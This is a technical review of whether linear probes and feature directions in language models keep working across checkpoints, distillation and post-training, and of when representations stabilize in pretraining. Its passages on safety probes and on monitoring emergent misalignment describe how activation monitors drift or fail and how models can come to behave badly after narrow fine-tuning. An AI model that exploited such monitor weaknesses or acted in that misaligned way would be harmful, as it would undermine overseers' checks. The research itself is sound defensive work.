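Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both the angle and the accuracy for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each has two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger model R1.

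The probes learned to detect unsafe requests from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. A safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt it hadn't seen and on a separate set, OR-Bench. The angle is between the two models' *safety directions*, each of which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Since this direction is a difference of averages, it has no random starting weights, and Tsatsos found that correcting for sampling noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

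| Successor | Turn of the safety direction | Change in AUROC, XSTest | Change in AUROC, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 30.5° to 35.1° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Instruction-tuned | 17.1° to 33.6° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

On the base models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest and 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. So a rotation of about 30 degrees barely reduced the probes' accuracy, and the size of the rotation didn't predict how much accuracy changed.

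These changes compare the old probe's performance on the new model with its performance on the old one. They slightly understate how much the rotation hurts performance, because the classes are easier to separate in the new models. The performance lost by not retraining is the gap between the old probe and one trained on the new model. On XSTest, that gap is still small, at 0.006 to 0.033 for the distilled models and 0.010 to 0.027 for the instruction-tuned ones.

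Tsatsos also converted the AUROCs into class separations. On the distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that the successor's own probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that cos θ predicts. Each figure is uncertain by at least 11 percentage points, and on the instruction-tuned models the old probe sometimes kept less than predicted, so the excess may not be real.

To test whether distillation affected the representation of safety in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Most of the labels came from dividing the groups of prompts arbitrarily into two halves. The control directions turned by about as much as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every model family. The directions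 may have all rotated together, or each may have turned by a similar amount on its own. Checking whether the angles between them stayed the same would help to distinguish these two explanations.

The study provides little evidence about whether a probe still works after reinforcement learning, because the activations hardly changed in the available checkpoints trained only by that method. Their cosine similarity to the base model's activations was at least 0.9998.

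### Reading the text or reading the answer

Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the bare request. Post-training might change activations more at later positions in the prompt, where the model prepares its reply. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared these two sets of positions in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained a probe at each layer of one version, tested it on the other, and measured how much class separation it lost compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version.

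At the positions of the text itself, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. But many of these probes were close to perfect, and a near-perfect probe can lose little even when the direction has turned, as the calculation above shows. The short chat messages are more informative. Their separations were between 1.30 and 2.48, and the largest loss for any model was 0.16.

At the last position, from which the model produces its answer, the loss of separation grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For scale, a drop in separation from 2.5 to 1.5 lowers the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.86. Probes retrained at this position still worked, but in four of the six families they did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. So the direction had changed, and in some models the information had also become harder to read.

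Laubrock also compared two sets of activations using a similarity score that ignores rotation. For the OLMo and Apertus models, the score was 0.97 or higher at the text positions but as low as 0.44 at the answer position, which suggests that a single rotation wouldn't align the activations there. With only 238 texts, the score is biased upward, so the contrast between positions is more informative than the high values.

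Laubrock rescaled each model's activations using that model's own averages and spreads, so the experiment tests directions but not thresholds. The experiment also covers truth judgments and hotel reviews, but only at the answer position, where losses in the upper layers were mostly 0.5 to 1.1.

Changing the text can degrade a probe's performance more than changing the model. Laubrock trained a probe on newspaper articles and applied it to chat messages in the same model. The probe ranked the messages in the wrong order, with a separation of about −0.5 in the Gemma and Qwen models.

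### Thresholds, and changes a probe should detect

The threshold problem appears in the models that Tsatsos studied. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. AUROC on these prompts changed by no more than 0.042, so the increase probably comes largely from higher scores for harmful and harmless prompts alike. Moving to new text caused a bigger failure in the opposite direction, with a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts catching only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

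A probe is harder to judge when fine-tuning targets the property it measures. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about a fictional company and its AI's habits. They either trained the post-trained model directly or *grafted* the change, by training the pretrained base model on the documents and adding the resulting weight change to the post-trained model. They fitted truth probes to the unmodified post-trained model, using 1,600 true and false statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts, then applied the frozen probes to the altered models.

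The table shows the AUROC of these frozen probes, averaged over layers and four invented habits. The test prompts use a different format from the prompts used to train the probes.

| Model | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Grafted | 0.949 | 0.979 |
| Trained directly | 0.899 | 0.939 |

On average, the probes stayed accurate, and grafting affected them less than direct training did. For one of the four habits, however, direct training lowered the probe's AUROC on Qwen to 0.835.

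On Qwen, the drop was larger when the probes were used to distinguish real things from fictional ones. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after grafting and to 0.65 after direct training, while on Llama it barely changed. In the directly trained Qwen models, the average probability of being real that the probes assigned fell from 76% to 60% for real people, companies and objects, and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up ones.

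The probes may not have failed, because the directly trained Qwen model had itself become worse at judging what exists. It gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real. A probe that follows the model's beliefs should score worse against the facts when those beliefs become less accurate. But a frozen probe's score could also drop if the model still separated fact from fiction along a direction that had turned. If a probe refitted to the altered model did much better, the direction must have turned. If it did equally badly, the model probably no longer separates fact from fiction as clearly.

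How scores move along a fixed direction can also be useful. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this movement to detect *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Before fine-tuning, they computed seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had shifted along each direction.

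A model fitted on other fine-tuning runs then converted the seven shifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. Across 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. But harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations. Two Llama runs shifted equally far along the main axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Only the pattern across all seven directions distinguished them. The main experiments used short fine-tuning runs of 1,000 examples, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that other training methods or longer runs may require recalibration.

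### Probes across pretraining

Few published studies seem to have applied a concept probe from one pretraining checkpoint to another. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace did so with 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At layer 15 of each checkpoint, they computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation on ordinary instructions from the average on harmful prompts. They then used the direction from one checkpoint to rank prompts at all the others.

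- The direction from the untrained network ranked prompts poorly at early checkpoints but well at later ones.
- Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse after post-training.
- Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models. Directions from the post-trained models also began to work on checkpoints from around that step.

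Step 80,000 is less than a tenth of the way through the main stage of pretraining, so these results suggest that a probe from a fairly early checkpoint can keep working on later ones. They also suggest that accuracy again depends only loosely on the angle. The largest single rotation came between the base model and the first post-trained checkpoint, but directions from step 80,000 or later still worked after it.

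The first result should be read with caution, because a direction from an untrained network can't represent harm, so its success at later checkpoints must come from something simpler. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections with different vocabularies, and a direction fitted to them separates them almost perfectly even in the untrained network. Maruyama and Pace also tested each checkpoint's own direction on prompts that differ in harmful content but share their structure, and the untrained network scored near chance on these. They tested directions across checkpoints only on the first, easier set of prompts, so it remains unknown whether a direction's ability to detect harm itself carries over from one checkpoint to another.

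Their control with random labels points to another problem. They shuffled the "safe" and "harmful" labels 20 times and computed a direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, but at late checkpoints individual shuffles scored far above or below chance. The clusters of activations become much tighter during training. When two clusters are far apart relative to their width, many directions separate them, including some that have little to do with the difference between "safe" and "harmful".

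Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested a different kind of probe across pretraining checkpoints. It is a small transformer that reads the activations of every layer and predicts whether the model will solve a given problem in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and it doesn't represent a concept as a single direction. A probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B had an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the last checkpoint. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 reached 0.778 at the last checkpoint, so using the probe from 1.2 million steps earlier lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. In Apertus-8B, the AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the end.

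Linear probes averaged only 0.58 on these tasks even at the checkpoint they were trained on, so the study can't show how a linear probe's performance changes as training continues. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and success doesn't depend on the particular weights. That may be too strong, because hard problems tend to stay hard throughout training, and a probe that recognized difficult questions would also work across checkpoints. A classifier given only the question would test this.

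One of the paper's experiments separates ranking from calibration. Adding random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint cut the model's actual success rate from 50% to 29%. The probe's AUROC was still 0.76, but its average prediction fell only from 52% to 46%, so someone who relied on the predicted rate would have missed most of the drop.

Researchers can also test an old direction by using it as a *steering vector*, which they add to a model's activations to change its behavior. If the correct direction has turned by 35 degrees, an old vector of length one pushes with strength 0.82 along the new direction and 0.57 at right angles to it. A longer vector can make up for the lost strength, but it also increases the push at right angles.

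Maruyama and Pace found that directions from step 100,000 onward modestly changed how often the finished chat model refused requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent, and scaling them down didn't make them reliable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for character traits transfer from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus-8B to the finished models, and that vectors from later checkpoints have stronger effects. The exception in Apertus is "evil", whose vectors from before 13 trillion training tokens hardly affected the chat model. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) examines when during training concepts first become steerable, which doesn't establish how long an old vector keeps working.

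### What to check before reusing a probe

For many properties, refitting a probe takes little work. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so the old labelled prompts can be run through the new checkpoint without relabelling. Reusing the old probe saves more work when the labels describe the model's own behavior, such as whether it solved a problem, because those labels have to be collected again for each checkpoint. Even then, a small labelled sample is enough to compare the old probe with a refitted one on examples that neither has seen.

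| Old probe's ranking | Refitted probe's ranking | Old threshold | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Works | Little has changed along the probe | Keep the probe |
| Good | Good | Fails | Scores have shifted or changed scale | Set a new threshold |
| Poor | Good | Any | The direction has turned | Use the refitted probe |
| Poor | Poor | Any | The property is no longer easy to read here | Try other layers and positions |

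The angle between the old and refitted probes helps explain a failure, but it needs a baseline. In Tsatsos's data, the cosine similarity between the weights of the base model's probe and the distilled model's probe was 0.67 to 0.77, or an angle of 40 to 48 degrees. Some of that angle may come from fitting alone, but Tsatsos didn't measure how far apart two probes for the same model would be. Fitting two probes to different halves of the prompts at one checkpoint would provide the baseline, much as a null step does for a dictionary.

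Control directions help interpret both a probe's rotation and its AUROC. If directions for unrelated labels rotate as far as the probe's direction, the rotation isn't specific to the property. If directions from shuffled labels rank the test examples nearly as well as the probe does, the probe's AUROC is weak evidence that it detects the property. It also helps to compare the probe with a classifier given only the words, since a probe that merely detects keywords will transfer to almost any checkpoint. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, but on OR-Bench the margin for Llama was only 0.03.

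## Do representations stabilize early?

Different properties of a network's representations can stabilize at different times during training. These include the tokens on which features fire, the arrangement of activations relative to one another, feature directions in fixed coordinates, and how much the model's output depends on each feature. The common view that representations form early and are only refined later seems to conflict with evidence that feature directions keep turning, but the view and the evidence are often based on measurements of different properties.

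### Three sources of the claim

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and compared each layer during training with its own final state. Layers closer to the input reached their final form earlier, though the very top layers were an exception to this order. They then proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one by one, starting nearest the input. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

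The claim that representations in language models stabilize early comes mainly from Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and compared what each attention and feed-forward block adds to the residual stream at each checkpoint with what it adds at the last one. They conclude that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilize within the first 20% of training. At that point, the average similarity score in the 2.8-billion-parameter model is 0.8 for feed-forward blocks and 0.7 for attention, where 1 means identical. In the two smallest models it is about 0.5. In all five models, earlier layers stabilize before later ones.

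The strongest recent claim for early stabilization comes from *Features have life history. And we should care*, which reports that the rate at which new features appear falls about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. The paper identifies a small group of long-lived latents, called carriers, and finds that 73% of them in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M already exist by step 1,000. The researchers propose that training largely selects the carriers in the first 1% and adjusts directions around them in the other 99%.

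### Scores that a rotation can't change

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares two sets of activations recorded on the same inputs. It first keeps the directions that account for 99% of each set's variance. It then finds the pair of linear combinations of these directions, one from each set, that correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. Because the search covers all linear combinations, rotating one set doesn't change the score.

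Diehl Martinez and colleagues used *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend over SVCCA. Let X and Y hold the activations at two checkpoints, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. Now suppose the second checkpoint is a rotated copy of the first, so that Y = XR with RᵀR = RRᵀ = I. The rows of XR still average to zero, and

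CKA(X, XR) = ‖RᵀXᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖RᵀXᵀXR‖) = ‖XᵀX‖² / ‖XᵀX‖² = 1,

because multiplying a matrix by a rotation on either side leaves ‖·‖ unchanged. CKA can therefore equal 1 after every feature direction has turned by 90 degrees.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a comparison that ignores rotation, because two networks trained from different random weights can represent the same things in differently rotated spaces. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether an old probe will still work, since a probe depends on the rotation.

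CKA has a second limitation, which concerns even the parts of a representation that a rotation leaves alone. Directions with large variance dominate it. Imagine activations with one direction of variance 20 and 100 directions of variance 1. If training keeps the large direction and replaces the other 100 with unrelated ones, CKA is

20² / (20² + 100) = 0.8,

although 83% of the variance is new. If training instead replaces only the large direction, CKA is 0.2. A score of 0.8 is therefore compatible with most features having changed, and a low score with most having stayed the same.

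The table shows how four kinds of change would affect the four kinds of stability, if each change happened alone.

| Change in the network | Firing patterns | CKA | Cosine with old direction | Effect of removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole space rotates, and all weights follow | Same | 1 | Falls for most features | Same |
| One feature turns, and the weights that read it follow | Nearly the same | Slightly below 1 | Falls for that feature | Nearly the same |
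| One feature starts firing on new tokens | Change for that feature | Slightly below 1 | 1 | May change |
| Later layers rely more on one feature | Same | 1 | 1 | Grows |

### Firing patterns: early for some features

The carriers' firing patterns resemble their final versions by step 1,000, and about a third of the carriers fire weakly even in the untrained network. These latents probably respond to particular tokens, whose random embeddings differ from one another before training, so this kind of early stability requires little learning.

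The 40-fold fall in the birth rate is hard to interpret because the gaps between checkpoints grow from 1,000 steps to as many as 40,000, and a latent can be born at most once per gap. Even if every latent in Pythia-160M were replaced at every checkpoint, the largest possible turnover, births per step would still fall about 40-fold between the first gap and the one from step 40,000 to 80,000. The raw counts are better evidence that births became rarer, because they fall even though the later gaps allow more time for births. *Features have life history. And we should care* counts each new latent once for every test token on which it fires. By this measure, it finds 1.29 million births in the first 1,000 steps of Pythia-160M, 154,000 in the next 9,000 steps and 91,000 in the remaining 133,000. Pythia-410M shows the same decline.

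The shares of carriers that exist by step 1,000 are less informative. A feature that forms after step 40,000 can't meet the four-checkpoint requirement for carriers, however important it is. The researchers argue that their threshold doesn't create the result, since stricter thresholds strengthen it:

| Checkpoints required | Carriers in Pythia-160M | Present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 6 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
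| At least 5 of 6 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| All 6 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

But the same 37 latents appear in every row. The percentage rises only because the stricter rules exclude latents that formed later, and the last row must be 100% because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

The carriers are also only 2% of the active latents in the finished Pythia-160M and 1% in Pythia-410M. For Pythia-160M, the paper reports that among latents alive at step 1,000, 43% of the quarter that fire most broadly survive to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter that fire most narrowly. If survival rises with breadth, the rates for the two middle quarters lie between these, and 11% to 32% of all latents alive at step 1,000 survive. Most firing patterns from that step would then be gone by the end of training.

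However, that conclusion depends on the dictionaries, because a latent survives only if researchers can match it across five consecutive pairs of separately trained dictionaries. If retraining alone broke 20% to 35% of the matches in each pair, a model whose features never changed would show the same survival rate. Researchers therefore can't tell from the survival figures how many firing patterns really changed.

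It is also unclear how the researchers chose the carriers. About 340 latents, or 43% of the broadest quarter of the 3,198 active at step 1,000, have an unbroken history from that step onward, but only 37 carriers do. The methods section doesn't mention a further filter, but an appendix caption describes the carriers as also "root-level", meaning broad, with a "monotonically sharpening decoder". If the researchers required decoder columns to approach their final direction steadily, that selection would partly explain their finding that the carriers' directions settle gradually.

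Other features form late. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to find crosscoder features of known types. Features that depend on the previous token appear at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. *Induction features*, which fire when a token recurs and help predict whatever followed it the first time, mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as do features that depend on the wider context. That range is 7% to 70% of the way through training, so most of these features can't have stabilized in the first 1%.

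### Relative geometry: earlier in larger models

Representations are stable in the next sense if activations keep the same lengths, distances and angles relative to one another, ignoring any rotation they all share. CKA approximates this, and the CKA results of Diehl Martinez and colleagues support earlier settling in larger models, but "stabilize" is a strong word for scores of 0.7 and 0.8. They counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached just 0.45 in the first 10% of training. They also measured what each block adds to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself, where most of the dictionary studies look for features.

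For small models, a second method agrees that settling is late. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary out of the model's own activations:

1. Take the activation of the next token in a fixed text and rebuild it from a few activations already in the dictionary.
2. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, add the new activation to the dictionary, labelled with its token and context.
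3. Compare two checkpoints by dividing the number of labels that both dictionaries contain by the number that appear in either.

Every decision in this procedure depends on inner products and lengths, so rotating all the activations would not change the labels. In Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, only the first two layers converge to their final dictionaries, and they do so in the last third of training.

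Some of this change may come from activations getting shorter. *Features have life history. And we should care* reports that in Pythia-160M, the average length of an activation at layers 2, 5 and 8 falls by more than half between step 10,000 and the end of training. If Leask and colleagues used the same error threshold at every checkpoint, shorter activations would exceed it less often, and the dictionaries would differ for that reason alone. Scale can't explain all of the change, though, because CKA isn't affected by overall scale and still shows small models settling late.

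A third measure, *effective rank*, estimates how many directions share the variance. It equals the number of dimensions when variance is spread evenly and 1 when a single direction holds all of it. Rotation and overall scale don't affect it, and computing it doesn't require a trained dictionary. These are its values in the residual stream at four layers that the paper on carriers examined.

| Step | Pythia-160M, layer 2 | Pythia-160M, layer 11 | Pythia-410M, layer 11 | Pythia-410M, layer 17 |
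|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 378 | 191 | 160 | 278 |
| 40,000 | 298 | 85 | 22 | 56 |
| 80,000 | 257 | 84 | 11 | 27 |
| 120,000 | 224 | 28 | 7 | 14 |
| 143,000 | 205 | 13 | 6 | 14 |

The geometry of these layers was still changing in the second half of training. The effective rank of layer 11 of Pythia-160M dropped between steps 80,000 and 120,000, even though the model's loss fell smoothly over the same period. Layers 5 and 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 23 of Pythia-410M changed much less after step 40,000. As with CKA, a few directions of very large variance can determine the effective rank, so a drop doesn't mean that the weaker features disappeared.

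There is little evidence from larger models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks the distribution of variance across directions in OLMo-2 and in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters. It finds three phases during pretraining, with the same pattern at different depths. These phases are hard to reconcile with a geometry that is fixed at the start, although the distribution of variance can't show whether particular tokens kept their relative positions.

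### Directions in fixed coordinates: late, with two possible excuses

Cosines between feature directions at different checkpoints do change when features rotate, and by that measure features settle late. Features could still stabilize early in another sense, because the whole space may rotate while they keep their positions relative to one another. Much of the measured movement may also come from the dictionaries rather than the model.

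Token embeddings avoid the second problem because they are part of the model's weights, so measuring them doesn't require fitting a dictionary. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) measures the average distance between 1,000 randomly chosen embeddings and their final versions, and finds that embeddings keep moving after their linguistic structure has stabilized. This distance reflects changes in length as well as direction.

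The same paper offers evidence against the first explanation. It compares the similarity of every pair of embeddings in Pythia at steps 20,000 and 142,000. Rotating all the embeddings together would leave these similarities essentially unchanged. But rare technical nouns moved closer to their plurals, while common words such as "of" moved away from word fragments such as "teasp". At least some embeddings therefore moved relative to others during the last 86% of training. These pairs changed the most of any in the vocabulary, so they don't show how much a typical pair changed.

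We don't yet know how much the feature directions within a layer move together and how much they move separately. McCann found that a single rotation repaired most of the reconstruction loss between two checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which suggests that much of the movement is shared. If applying such a rotation to early decoder columns brought their cosines with the final ones close to 1, the directions would have been stable relative to one another from the early checkpoint on.

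The wide gaps between checkpoints in the carrier study and the decay of the learning rate also make it hard to tell when directions settle.

### Causal role: still growing in the smallest model tested

A feature can keep its firing pattern and its direction while the rest of the network comes to depend on it more. The removal test in *Features have life history. And we should care* measures this dependence. Besides the carriers, the researchers removed two other groups of about the same size, one of broad latents that didn't last as long and one of narrow latents matched on layer and firing rate. The table gives the results for the finished models, with 95% intervals.

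| Latents removed | Added loss, Pythia-160M (nats) | Added loss, Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad latents with shorter histories | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow latents | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, long-lived latents clearly matter more than equally broad ones with shorter histories. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for these two groups overlap. The reported importance of carriers in Pythia-160M is about 91 times that of narrow latents, but the estimate for narrow latents can't be distinguished from zero. In Pythia-410M, the ratio is about 2.

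Removing the carriers from Pythia-160M does more damage as training proceeds. The main text calls this increase monotonic, although a figure caption notes a temporary dip at step 120,000, when layer 11 was reorganizing. For Pythia-410M, the paper says only that the damage stays high throughout. The increase in Pythia-160M suggests that the model came to rely more on these latents long after their firing patterns had become recognizable.

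Two simpler causes could contribute to it. Only 37 of the 51 carriers exist at step 1,000, so removing the carriers means removing more latents at later checkpoints. A model that still predicts poorly also has less performance to lose. Following the same 37 latents throughout and comparing them with a matched group at each checkpoint would address both problems.

*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) supports the same conclusion for Pythia but not for every model. It measures the effects of concepts at six layers and eight checkpoints. In each Pythia model tested, the effects tend to grow with training at all six layers. In EuroBERT-210M, a multilingual model that fills in masked words, they tend to shrink at every layer on two of the three main objectives. Causal roles can therefore keep changing without growing. Bayazit and colleagues likewise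 found that the latents behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B changed in importance long after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

### The form of the claim that survives

The best evidence that representations stabilize early comes from the firing patterns of some latents. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, a small set of broad latents is recognizable by about 1% of training and keeps much the same firing patterns afterwards. This finding doesn't extend to features in general, because the study selected these latents for their persistence and Pythia-6.9B forms whole classes of features much later.

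The relative geometry of representations can stabilize early in a weaker sense. By 20% of training, the block outputs of Pythia-2.8B broadly resemble their final versions, as measured by a score that gives most weight to the largest directions. The same is not true of most layers in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. It is unknown whether this trend toward earlier settling with size continues in models much larger than 2.8 billion parameters.

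No study described here shows that directions in fixed coordinates stabilize within the first 1% of training, and the evidence on causal roles mostly suggests that they keep changing. A high CKA score, even early in training, is therefore not enough to justify reusing a probe or a dictionary.

Freeze Training could be used to test whether the late movement matters for the network's performance. In the image classifiers of Raghu and colleagues, freezing the lower layers partway through training did not appear to reduce accuracy, so later changes to those layers weren't needed for it. One could freeze the lower half of a Pythia model at 20% of training, let the upper half continue, and compare the final loss with an ordinary run's. If the loss barely changed, most of the later movement in the lower half would have been unnecessary for prediction, even though it would have broken any instrument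 fitted before it. Freezing would also prevent the residual stream from rotating as a whole, because the frozen layers would keep writing in the old coordinates.
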